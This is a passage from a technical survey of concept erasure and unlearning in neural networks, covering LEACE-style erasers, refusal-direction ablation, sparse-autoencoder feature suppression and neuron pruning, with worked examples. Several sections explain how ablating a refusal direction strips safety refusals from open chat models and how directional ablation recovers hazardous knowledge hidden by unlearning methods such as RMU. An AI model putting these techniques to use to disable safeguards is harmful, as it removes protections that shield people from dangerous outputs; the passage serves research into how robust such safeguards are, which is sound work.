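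*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to facial attributes in photographs of celebrities, encoded by four image models. It tested 85 pairs, each consisting of an attribute to erase and a task to preserve. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On photographs of new people, the linear probe averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, because the class means no longer matched exactly. An MLP averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

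Results are more mixed for larger language models. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased three concepts from the middle-layer activations of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters: gender, whether a response was safe, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). After LEACE, an MLP still beat the majority guess by 18 to 19 percentage points on average, and it fell to chance in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. Linear methods were enough to erase sycophancy, so most of the remaining information concerned gender and safety.

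LEACE gives the classes the same mean but not the same covariance, so some information remains in how they spread. A nonlinear probe can detect that one class varies more along some direction. Avitan and colleagues therefore added a step that deletes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. This roughly halved the average leakage, to about 9 points. Gender still leaked by 14.8 points and safety by 11.5, so the classes remained distinguishable after both steps.

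The four-point example shows what such a step can cost. The covariance matrices of A and B are

Σ_A = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and Σ_B = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

Their difference is [[0, 2], [2, 0]], whose eigenvectors lie along the two diagonals. Deleting both directions removes the whole plane. Deleting x₂ alone would have been enough, because both classes then have the same x₁ values, 1 and −1. Losing two directions matters much less in a model with thousands of dimensions, but an eraser can still delete more than it needs to.

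### Erasers aimed at nonlinear probes

Kernel methods extend linear erasure by first computing additional features of each vector, such as products of its coordinates. In the four-point example, x₁x₂ is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, so a linear eraser using this feature can detect the class. This protects only against probes built from similar features. Belrose and colleagues report in *LEACE* that erasers fitted with one kernel (one choice of features) had not generalised well to others.

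Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, instead looked for a projection after which the classes have the same distribution. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps an r-dimensional subspace and deletes everything perpendicular to it. It measures the difference between two classes with the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are independent projected vectors from one class, b and b′ are from the other, and k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²) measures how close two vectors are. The discrepancy is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical. LEOPARD adjusts the subspace by gradient descent to reduce the discrepancy. On the four points, keeping only x₁ would make the discrepancy zero.

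LEOPARD works best after an initial pass with an orthogonal version of LEACE, because matching distributions on its own tends to leave strong linear signals. On BERT vectors for biographies covering 28 professions, Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers:

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
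| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Near-complete erasure of gender reduced profession accuracy by 14 to 26 points. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that a linear projection is an imprecise way to remove a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly, because it may have to delete a large subspace.

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, LEOPARD left a score of 98.0 for gender among surgeons and nurses, almost the same as LEACE. The settings in that comparison only had to make linear probes fail, and the ones that best preserved the task were chosen, which favours keeping many dimensions. A nonlinear eraser tuned against linear probes provides little protection against nonlinear probes.

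Obliviator, which Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti introduced in 2025, works in rounds. As Avitan and colleagues describe it, each round trains an encoder to make the vectors less dependent on the concept while keeping information useful for a task, then refines the result with a kernel method. The output can have a different number of dimensions from the input, in which case it cannot go straight back into the model.

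Avitan and colleagues' own method, MANCE, keeps the original dimensions. It rests on the hypothesis that natural activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that edits along this surface do less damage to other information. It repeats these steps for 60 rounds:

1. Train an MLP to predict the concept from the current vectors, starting afresh every eight rounds.
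2. For each vector, find the nearest unedited vectors and the main directions in which they vary.
3. Compute the direction in which the MLP's prediction changes fastest, and keep only the part that lies along those main directions, giving more weight to those in which the neighbours vary most.
4. Shrink the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

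The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and the covariance step. Avitan and colleagues compared methods while limiting how much accuracy each could lose on another concept, such as profession when erasing gender. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the MLP was, on average, than always guessing the most common class.

| Method | Loss of at most 1 point | At most 3 points | At most 10 points |
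|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| LEACE and covariance step | 9.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| MANCE++ without the surface constraint | 5.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each average includes only the cases in which a method stayed within the limit, so a looser limit can make a method look worse. MANCE++ met the one-point limit in 33 of 39 cases. The paper gives two incompatible counts for Obliviator, 13 and 39, so that method's average is hard to interpret.

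These figures probably overstate MANCE++'s performance. Avitan and colleagues selected the best round using the same test data they report results on. Their test MLP was also weaker than the one that guided the edits, with 128 hidden neurons instead of 512 and at most 200 training steps instead of 800. Nobody has shown that a larger probe would also fail. MANCE is also slow. Erasing gender from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's activations took about eight minutes, compared with four seconds for LEACE, and every new input requires another search for neighbours.

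### An eraser with a guarantee

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, start from the principle that an eraser should remove the concept and nothing else. They train an encoder e that turns an activation vector x into an erased vector, and a decoder d that tries to rebuild x from the erased vector and the concept label z. Training minimises

L = E‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ·HSIC(e(X), Z)

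The first term is the reconstruction error. HSIC, weighted by λ, is a kernel-based measure of dependence that is zero only when the erased vector and the label are independent. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can drop the concept without making reconstruction harder.

Let z be 1 for class A and −1 for class B. For the four points, the encoder can output x₁, which is independent of the class, and the decoder can then recover each point exactly as (x₁, z·x₁).

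Simai and colleagues prove that an encoder like this one is as good as possible. Write R = e(X) for the erased vector and H for entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a variable. They state the result for discrete variables. If R is independent of the concept Z, then

I(X; R) = I(X, Z; R) (R depends only on X)

= I(Z; R) + I(X; R | Z) (chain rule)

= H(X | Z) − H(X | R, Z) (R is independent of Z)

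The information that R keeps about X therefore cannot exceed H(X | Z). It reaches this limit when R and Z together determine X (perfect reconstruction). In the example, X contains two bits and the limit is one bit, which x₁ reaches.

The guarantee also assumes that X = f(U, Z), where U is everything else about the input and is independent of Z. Under that assumption, R preserves all the information in U. Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealised, and it clearly fails for gender and profession. If U contains information about Z, no encoder can keep all of U and remove all of Z. In simulations by Simai and colleagues, small violations of the assumption caused correspondingly small losses.

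Even where the assumption holds, the theorem describes an encoder that meets both conditions exactly, but doesn't guarantee that training will find one. On BERT biographies, the method kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy at about 56%. At a similar gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 61%, even though it had access to the profession labels. These are good results, but 56% is slightly better than guessing, and a classifier's accuracy can't establish independence.

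Researchers can also use the decoder to test whether a model uses a concept. Simai and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the last-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B, with toxicity as the concept. While the model generated text, they shifted each activation by the difference between its "non-toxic" and "toxic" reconstructions. The text's average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, so the information they changed affects the output. An edit that used only a linear map and a shift lowered the score to 0.078, and the text was about as relevant to the prompt. The comparison provides little evidence about nonlinear use in earlier layers, because the last layer feeds straight into a linear map.

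With this edit, the autoencoder replaces the concept instead of leaving a gap. The original model needs an ordinary activation vector as input, so the user has to choose a label for the decoder, such as "non-toxic". The decoder then generates the replacement from what it has learned about activations with that label.

### Limits on perfect erasure

A stricter ceiling applies to information about a task. Let Y be the task label, such as profession. If R is independent of Z, then

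I(R; Y) ≤ I(R; Y, Z) = I(R; Z) + I(R; Y | Z) = I(R; Y | Z) ≤ H(Y | Z)

So a perfectly erased vector can contain at most H(Y | Z) bits of information about the task, which is the uncertainty about the task label Y that remains once the concept Z is known. For the surgeons and nurses in the test data above, H(Y) is about 0.98 bits and H(Y | Z) is about 0.51. Perfectly erasing gender would therefore leave at most 0.51 bits of information about who is a surgeon and who is a nurse, whatever the method.

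Even an eraser that reaches independence can leave the concept recoverable within groups. He and colleagues proved that this must happen whenever the task and the concept are associated and the erased vector still says something about the task. Suppose instead that, among people with the same profession, the distribution of R were the same for men and women. Write q₁ and q₀ for the share of women and of men who are nurses. Then

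P(R | woman) − P(R | man) = (q₁ − q₀)·(P(R | nurse) − P(R | surgeon))

If R is independent of gender, the left side is zero. Since q₁ and q₀ differ, R must then have the same distribution for nurses and surgeons, so it contains no information about profession. The problem with refitted classifiers after LEACE is a linear case of this result, and no nonlinear eraser can avoid it.

He and colleagues tested the practical consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has been treated. After LEACE, an attacker could still predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. The overall scores hide this leak, because across all patients an attacker who saw only the erased vectors reached 0.804, which is below the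 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives.

Another defence made tubes easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. It subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube from every image that has one. Most patients with a tube also have a collapsed lung, so this difference partly represents the diagnosis. Subtracting it therefore helps distinguish patients with collapsed lungs who have a tube from those who don't. Within diagnoses, the AUROC of MLP attackers was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the unedited vectors.

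He and colleagues also devised a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis instead of across all patients. It made the tube about as hard to detect within a diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.767, and did much less damage to the task. A linear probe for collapsed lungs scored 0.907 on the unedited vectors, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the new version. However, the vectors again contain whatever information the diagnosis gives about the tube.

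Independence also doesn't necessarily stop someone with other information from recovering the class. In the four-point example, x₁ alone reveals nothing about the class, but anyone who learns x₂ from another source can recover the class by multiplying the two. He et al. give the same example with bits. In a transformer, an attention head could supply the missing value from another token.

These limits would hold even with unlimited computing power. Belrose and colleagues also conjecture a computational limit in *LEACE*. They suspect that nobody can feasibly edit activations to stop every nonlinear adversary from recovering a concept without damaging other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. They argue that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the activations might contain the concept in encrypted form.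 An eraser that couldn't break the encryption could still delete everything, but it couldn't tell which differences between vectors carry the concept and which it should preserve.

The newer erasers don't refute this conjecture. MANCE edits against one kind of MLP, and a network of that size couldn't detect an encrypted concept. Simai and colleagues prove what follows from independence, but their training procedure has to estimate dependence from a finite sample with a particular kernel, and encryption could defeat that estimate too. Ordinary training may never produce a concept so well hidden. The conjecture still implies that an eraser's guarantee has to rest on knowledge of how the network encodes the concept, which failed probes alone can't provide.

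## Ablating a single direction

Directional ablation deletes one direction from the residual stream, usually at every layer, so that a model stops showing some behaviour. Researchers have applied it most often to refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. Refusal is a useful test of what ablation removes, because once a model stops refusing, researchers can check whether it knows how to answer.

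### The projection and its weight form

To find the direction, a researcher runs two sets of prompts through the model, one with the target concept and one without, and averages the activations for each set at one layer and one token position. If the averages are μ_A and μ_B, the difference-in-means direction is

r = (μ_A − μ_B) / ‖μ_A − μ_B‖

Ablating r replaces each activation vector x with

x′ = x − r(r·x)

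For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1). The component of x along r is 0.6·3 + 0.8·1 = 2.6, so we subtract 2.6·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) from x. This leaves x′ = (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with r is zero.

The same edit can go into the weights. A component of the network writes to the residual stream through a matrix W, so if its internal values are z, it adds the vector Wz. Replacing W with

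W′ = W − r rᵀW

changes that contribution to Wz − r(r·Wz), which is the old contribution without its part along r. If every matrix that writes to the stream gets this edit, including the one that supplies each token's initial vector, no activation ever has a component along r. With the same r as before,

W = [[3, 0], [1, 5]] becomes W′ = [[1.44, −2.4], [−1.08, 1.8]]

The first column of W is the vector (3, 1), and it changes exactly as x did.

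Unlike LEACE, which edits activations while the model runs, this edit deletes the row rᵀW, here (2.6, 4), from the weights. Any other pair would have given the same W′, so nobody can work out the original pair from W′ alone. But r itself is easy to recover from the edit, as with LEACE. The edit also leaves the weights that read from the stream unchanged, so later layers can still respond if somebody adds a multiple of r back in.

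In some transformers the two forms of the edit are not equivalent. Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that recent Gemma and OLMo models rescale each coordinate of a component's output before adding it to the residual stream. Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and an edited matrix produces (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r. If the model then doubles the first coordinate, the result, (1.6, −0.6), has a component of 0.48 along r.

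### Where the guarantee holds

After the projection, the difference between the two averages is

(μ_A − μ_B) − r(r·(μ_A − μ_B)) = 0

because μ_A − μ_B is a multiple of r. The classes now have equal means, so by the LEACE theorem the edited activations linearly guard the concept. This is Mean Projection applied to a language model.

The proof covers only the activations that went into the averages. On different prompts, or at a different layer, the difference between the class means is some other vector d. Ablating r leaves d − r(r·d), whose length is

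‖d‖·√(1 − c²)

where c is the cosine of the angle between d and r. If d = (5, 0), then c = 0.6 and the remainder is (3.2, −2.4), which has length 4. So 80% of the gap between the classes is still there, and a linear probe can use it.

When a researcher ablates r at every layer, the guarantee no longer holds, even at the layer where they measured the class means. Edits to earlier layers change the activations that reach this layer, so its class means may now differ along a direction perpendicular to r. Directional ablation has this problem because it uses the same r at every layer, whereas concept scrubbing avoids it.

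Setting the component to zero can produce activations that the model rarely encounters. If the component averages 2 on ordinary prompts and 5 on prompts with the target concept, zero is unusual for both. LEACE preserves the overall mean, which keeps the edited activations closer to the values that later layers normally receive.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues published the founding result in June 2024. They computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction of this difference reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers on a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction to activations on harmless instructions made the models refuse those too. These results indicate that refusal depends on the direction and that adding it is enough to cause refusal.

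A projection adds no facts to the model. If a model refuses a question before the ablation and answers it correctly afterwards, the answer must have come from its weights, so refusal training had only suppressed it. The ablation also doesn't add abilities the model lacked. Young cites a study in which projecting out a single vector raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

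*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kissane and colleagues showing that base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests. An edited model that almost never refuses has therefore lost more refusal behavior than its safety training added, so it does not behave like a model that never had that training.

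### More than one direction

Joad and colleagues tested whether all refusals use the same direction. They computed 11 directions in each of three models, using requests that a model might decline for different reasons, such as being harmful, asking for professional advice, being too vague to answer, or assuming that the model had a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. By the formula above, ablating one direction leaves 80% to 92% of the gap between class means for another type of refusal.

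They then ablated each direction and counted how many previously refused prompts, from a pool shared by all the tests, the model stopped refusing:

| Model | Lowest of 11 directions | Median | Highest | Direction from a mixture of all 11 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% | 6.5% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 19.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

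Most single directions gave poor results, as expected given the limited guarantee. The success of the mixed direction suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a large component, which an average over one narrow set of prompts estimates badly.

Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the table. Ablating a direction from general safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for vague or impossible ones. On the shared pool, ablating the same direction stopped at most 14.1% of refusals. Still, both results show that one direction does not cover every kind of refusal.

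Adding the directions instead of ablating them hid these differences. At the strengths tested, nearly all of the 11 directions made the models refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. The wording varied, with one direction producing replies about not being human and another brief expressions of confusion.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They found whole cones of them, with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination

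λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular unit vectors and no λ is negative. Within such a cone, every direction affects refusal: adding it makes refusal more likely and ablating it makes refusal less likely.

Even if two directions b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, ablating b₁ at one layer may change how strongly b₂ appears at a later one, because the layers in between are nonlinear. Wollschläger and colleagues defined a stricter condition than perpendicularity, called representational independence, under which ablating either direction does not change how strongly the other appears across layers. They found several refusal directions that met this condition.

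It is risky to infer from a change in behaviour that a signal has gone. Suppose a model refuses when two independent signals add up to more than 4, and each equals 3 on a harmful prompt. Deleting either signal reduces the total to 3, so the model stops refusing, but the other signal is still in the residual stream at full strength.

The gradient search also makes the first of the three claims, that nobody trained a replacement into the network, less clear-cut. It doesn't change the network's weights, but unlike the difference-in-means method, which uses no target output, it adjusts r until the ablated model gives particular answers to harmful prompts.

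### Harmfulness without refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In two Llama models and one Qwen model, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token before the model's reply.

The model's mistakes were informative: it accepted some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests mostly had activations closer to those of other harmful requests. Just before the reply, their activations were closer to those of accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those just before the reply mainly reflect whether the model is about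 to refuse.

Clusters alone don't show that the model uses either signal, so Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model normally replies no. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply to yes, but with the refusal direction the reply was still no. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should also have pushed the reply towards yes.

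They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its representation of harmfulness, and that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning and jailbreaks are different from ablating a direction, but these results make it likely that an ablated model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it no longer acts on the distinction.

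The harmfulness directions varied more between types of risk than the refusal directions did. This fits with the results of Joad and colleagues, who found that safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague or impossible requests.

### Refusal that remains

Young compared an older and a newer release from each of several model families, using 972 harmful prompts and an automatic judge. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the four pairs of larger models refused before and after an edit based on the difference-in-means direction.

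| Older and newer release | Older, before | Older, after | Newer, before | Newer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% | 47.4% | 89.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% | 33.5% | 84.1% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7% | 32.8% | 73.6% | 28.5% |

The newer release in each pair retained between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one, averaged over this method and two related ones, so newer models were not uniformly harder to edit. Most of these differences are uncertain, because repeating the same edit with a different random seed could change the refusal rate by several points. Among the four pairs, only the OLMo increase exceeded both of Young's estimates of this variation.

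These figures don't measure how much refusal lies outside r. A search procedure chose the strength of each edit, under a limit on how far the model's responses to harmless prompts could change, so many of the edits may have been weaker than a full projection. The rescaling in Gemma and OLMo models also made the edits to those models incomplete. When Young corrected for it in one of the related methods, refusal fell by 3 to 20 points in the four affected models. Young lists other possible explanations, including that later layers compensate for the edit and that newer training spreads refusal over more directions, but measured neither.

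Training can reduce a model's dependence on a single direction. One defence that Young describes trains a model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is ablated, and it cut the success rate of that ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. The original finding therefore applies to how particular models learned to refuse, not to refusal in general. Ablating a single direction also rarely affects only the targeted behaviour. Young's earlier *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) found changes in maths scores ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8.

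### Switching off French

If ablating refusal exposes knowledge, ablating something closer to the knowledge might delete it. Several researchers have tried this with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands.

Suppressing a feature subtracts a·d from the activation, where d is the feature's direction and a is its current strength. Unlike a projection, this can leave a component along d, because features can overlap. For example, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and strengths 1 and 2 add up to (2.2, 1.6). Suppressing the first leaves (1.2, 1.6), which still has a component of 1.2 along (1, 0). The autoencoder's reconstruction is also never perfect, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that no edit to the features can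 change the part it misses.

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested such an edit on Gemma 3. Suppressing a single French-specific feature stopped the model from producing French, but it still understood French, and its general reasoning, measured by MMLU, was intact. The edited model therefore behaved differently from one trained without any French, which would also have failed the comprehension tests.

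*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) had already shown that changing a single feature at one layer of two Gemma models could switch their output from English to another language, with a success rate of up to 90%. Such a feature works more like a setting that selects the language than a store of vocabulary and grammar.

The French result shows that the ablation didn't remove French as a whole, but the model might still have lost some knowledge that it needs only for writing French. Reading a language doesn't require everything that writing it does, and a person can read French without remembering the gender of every noun.

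### Ablation as a test of other methods

Researchers have also turned directional ablation on models that had already been through unlearning. RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous topics towards an arbitrary vector, is the natural target. Suppose its only effect were to add c·u to the original activation h, where u is a unit vector. Ablating u would then give

(h + c·u) − u(u·h + c) = h − u(u·h)

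Ablating u removes the added vector completely, whatever the size of c. The only loss is the part of h that already lay along u. If u is random and the space has 4,096 dimensions, that part accounts on average for 1/4,096 of the squared length of h, so the model should recover almost all of its knowledge.

Researchers who ablated a single direction u in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B estimated it from the difference between that model's average activations and those of the original model. After the ablation, the model again wrote coherent text about hazardous topics. It regained most of the accuracy it had lost on biology questions and a little under half of what it had lost on cybersecurity questions. A projection can't supply the answers, so the recovered knowledge had been in the weights all along, and RMU had added something that hid it.

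The rest of the accuracy may be missing because RMU damaged some of the knowledge, or because it changed the network in ways that subtracting one vector can't undo. The second explanation probably accounts for much of this loss, given how much accuracy Deeb and Roger's retraining attack recovered from RMU models.

Later tests covered six versions of Llama 3 8B, each edited with a different unlearning method. The first test was whether the missing knowledge was only hidden behind refusals. Only one version, which used a variant of RMU, had a refusal direction clean enough for this test. Ablating that direction stopped the refusals but recovered no knowledge, so something other than refusal was blocking the answers in that model.

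The next step was to ablate the direction in which each unlearned model differed from the original on hazardous text. This recovered more than half of the lost accuracy for RMU and its variant. Ablating random directions recovered no significant amount. A model trained to say it didn't know regained a smaller share, and two others showed no confirmed recovery.

The NPO version also regained more than half of its lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but it wrote incoherent text regardless of the prompt. Even for RMU and its variant, fewer than half of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. Picking the right option out of four is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than explaining why it is right.

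The test can show that knowledge remains, but not that it is gone. If subtracting a vector brings knowledge back, the unlearning method had added an obstacle and left the knowledge in place. If nothing comes back, the knowledge may be gone, or the obstacle may not lie along the vector the tester chose.

### What one direction can hold

In principle, ablating a direction can remove knowledge. Suppose a single matrix W in a network records whether each of 100 organisations was founded in 1948 or 1949, with one column per organisation. Each column's component along r is +1 for 1948 and −1 for 1949, and nothing else in the network depends on the years. The weight edit deletes rᵀW, which is the only record of the 100 answers, so the edited weights would meet Deeb and Roger's condition for removal.

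Real knowledge is unlikely to lie along a single direction. At any one token, a direction carries one number, which is enough for a choice between two years. An account of how a virus enters a cell draws on many words and relations, which need many directions. A network can also store the same fact in several places, and the edit affects only what the network's matrices write along r.

A single direction can control a yes-or-no choice, such as whether a model refuses a request or whether it writes in French. Deleting the refusal direction let models give answers that were already in their weights, and suppressing the French feature stopped a model from writing French, though it could still read it. Both edits changed whether the models expressed what they knew, but left most or all of that knowledge in place. Deleting the knowledge requires finding the weights that store it.

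## Finding and pruning the neurons responsible

Localize-then-delete methods try to locate the parts of a network that store some knowledge and remove them. A researcher scores every neuron by how much it matters to that knowledge, then prunes the highest-scoring ones by setting their contribution to zero, without training in a replacement.

Most of these methods target the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers and hold most of a transformer's weights. In its simplest form, a feed-forward layer computes

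FF(z) = W_down σ(W_up z)

where z is the layer's input and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each neuron has one row of W_up, which sets how strongly it activates on a given input, and one column of W_down, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream. Zeroing the column is enough to silence the neuron. A developer who wants to remove information should zero the row as well, because it may still reveal what the neuron responded to, and Deeb and Roger's definition of removal covers every weight in the model.

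### Scoring neurons by activation

Selective pruning, which Pochinkov and Schoots introduced in 2023, compares how active a neuron is on forget data and on retain data:

score(n) = I(n, forget) / (I(n, retain) + ε)

The function I measures the neuron's importance on a dataset, for example by its average absolute activation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The researcher prunes the neurons with the highest scores and can then rescore the rest and prune again.

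An invented model has 80% accuracy on both forget and retain questions. For three of its neurons, the last two columns give the model's accuracy after pruning that neuron alone, and ε is small enough to ignore.

| Neuron | Activation on forget data | Activation on retain data | Score | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 45% | 50% |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 60% | 74% |
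| C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 78% | 76% |

Neuron B has the highest score, so a researcher pruning only one neuron would choose it. Pruning B lowers forget accuracy by 20 points and retain accuracy by 6. Pruning A would make the model forget more, but would lower retain accuracy by 30 points.

A small drop in average accuracy can mean that the model now fails on most of one narrow subject. B's average activation of 0.5 on retain data, for example, could come from an activation of 5 on one question in ten and zero on the others. If accuracy on that tenth fell from 80% to 20%, overall retain accuracy would drop by 6 points.

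The score also doesn't measure how much later layers use a neuron's output. They may not use a very active neuron at all, and they may depend heavily on one that is rarely active.

### Scoring neurons by their effect on the answer

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, scored neurons by their effect on a particular answer. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as the name of a capital city. Let P(v) be the probability of the correct word when one neuron's activation is v and the others in its layer keep their normal values. If the neuron's normal activation is a, its score is

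a·∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt = P(a) − P(0)

The left side is integrated gradients, which integrates the gradient of the probability as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this integral equals the drop in probability from ablating that neuron alone. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a few steps.

The gradient at the normal activation would not be enough to score the neuron. Suppose P(v) = min(v/2, 1) and a = 4. The gradient at 4 is zero because the probability has reached its maximum, yet ablating the neuron lowers the probability from 1 to 0. The integral gives the correct score of 1.

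Dai and colleagues repeated the calculation with several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of them. This filters out neurons that respond to a particular phrase. DEPN, a method Wu, Li and colleagues published in 2023, accumulates gradients in the same way for private text such as phone numbers, with P as the probability of the whole private string. It then sets the activations of the highest-scoring "privacy neurons" to zero.

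Scoring neurons one at a time fails when two of them do the same job. Suppose two neurons have activations a = b = 2, and the probability of the correct answer is

P = min((a + b)/2, 1)

Ablating either neuron alone leaves P at 1, so both score zero. Ablating both lowers P to 0. An activation score could find this pair, as long as both neurons have low activations on retain data, but it could also select neurons that have no effect on the answer.

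### Two pruning experiments

Dai and colleagues found about four "knowledge neurons" per fact in BERT, which supposedly held the fact. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, so most of that probability remained.

They also tried to erase whole relations, such as where people were born. For each relation, they zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that turned up most often, about 0.05% of the model's 36,864 feed-forward neurons. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric average probability of the right word. Zeroing the neurons for places of birth roughly doubled perplexity on that relation and raised it by about 1% on other relations. Zeroing those for places of work raised it by about 140% on that relation and about 10% on others. The pruning was selective but far from complete removal, since doubling the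 perplexity only halves the typical probability of the right word.

Results on newer models have been less predictable. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, used selective pruning as a baseline for removing either the ability to solve school maths problems or the ability to write Python from Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Selective pruning made the models forget maths while they kept their coding ability, but pruning just 0.01% of neurons to remove coding left a model producing nonsense. In Llama 3 8B, which has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, that share would be about 46 neurons.

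Li and colleagues think that coding and maths share neurons. They looked at two neurons in a Gemma model that were most active on programming keywords and syntax, and found that both also had positive activations on numbers. Shared neurons could explain a loss of maths ability, but nonsensical output suggests that the score selected neurons the model needs for text in general. A ratio computed from coding and maths problems cannot identify these neurons, because neither dataset represents ordinary text.

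### Adjusting activations instead of zeroing them

Li and colleagues therefore proposed Neuron Adjust, which leaves the neurons in place and shifts their activations while the model runs. For each neuron, it records the mean and standard deviation of the activation (before the nonlinear function) on forget data, μ_f and σ_f, and on retain data, μ_r and σ_r. It treats both distributions as normal. When a new value v arrives, the method computes its likelihood under each, p_f and p_r. If p_r is at least as large, v stays as it is. Otherwise, with probability p_f/(p_f + p_r), the method replaces v with

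v′ = μ_r − σ_r·(v − μ_f)/σ_f

For example, suppose a neuron's value averages 4 on coding problems, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 on maths problems, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The adjustment turns a value of 5, one standard deviation above the coding mean, into 0.5, one standard deviation below the maths mean. Li and colleagues flip the sign deliberately, as a penalty that grows with the distance from the forget mean.

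The method adjusted the 0.5%, 1.5% or 3% of neurons whose means differed most. Adjusting more neurons caused more forgetting and had little effect on MMLU, but the models lost slightly more of the skill they were meant to keep. Languages were harder to separate. In Llama 3 8B, the method could remove English, Spanish or Hindi fairly cleanly, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also substantially damaged at least one other language.

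Neuron Adjust makes a neuron contribute a value chosen to resemble its activity on other material, whereas an ablated neuron contributes nothing or a fixed neutral value. The method is therefore close to substitution rather than pure deletion, although it involves no training. As with LEACE, anyone who has the model can switch the edit off.

The most effective method in the same paper, Key Space Detection, suppresses the skill rather than deleting it. It checks whether a layer's activations fall inside a box around the values typical of the forget data. If they do, it stops the model and prints a fixed message that the query is not valid. For most targets, it cut the forgotten skill by more than 80% and other abilities by less than 10%.

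### Does localization guide editing?

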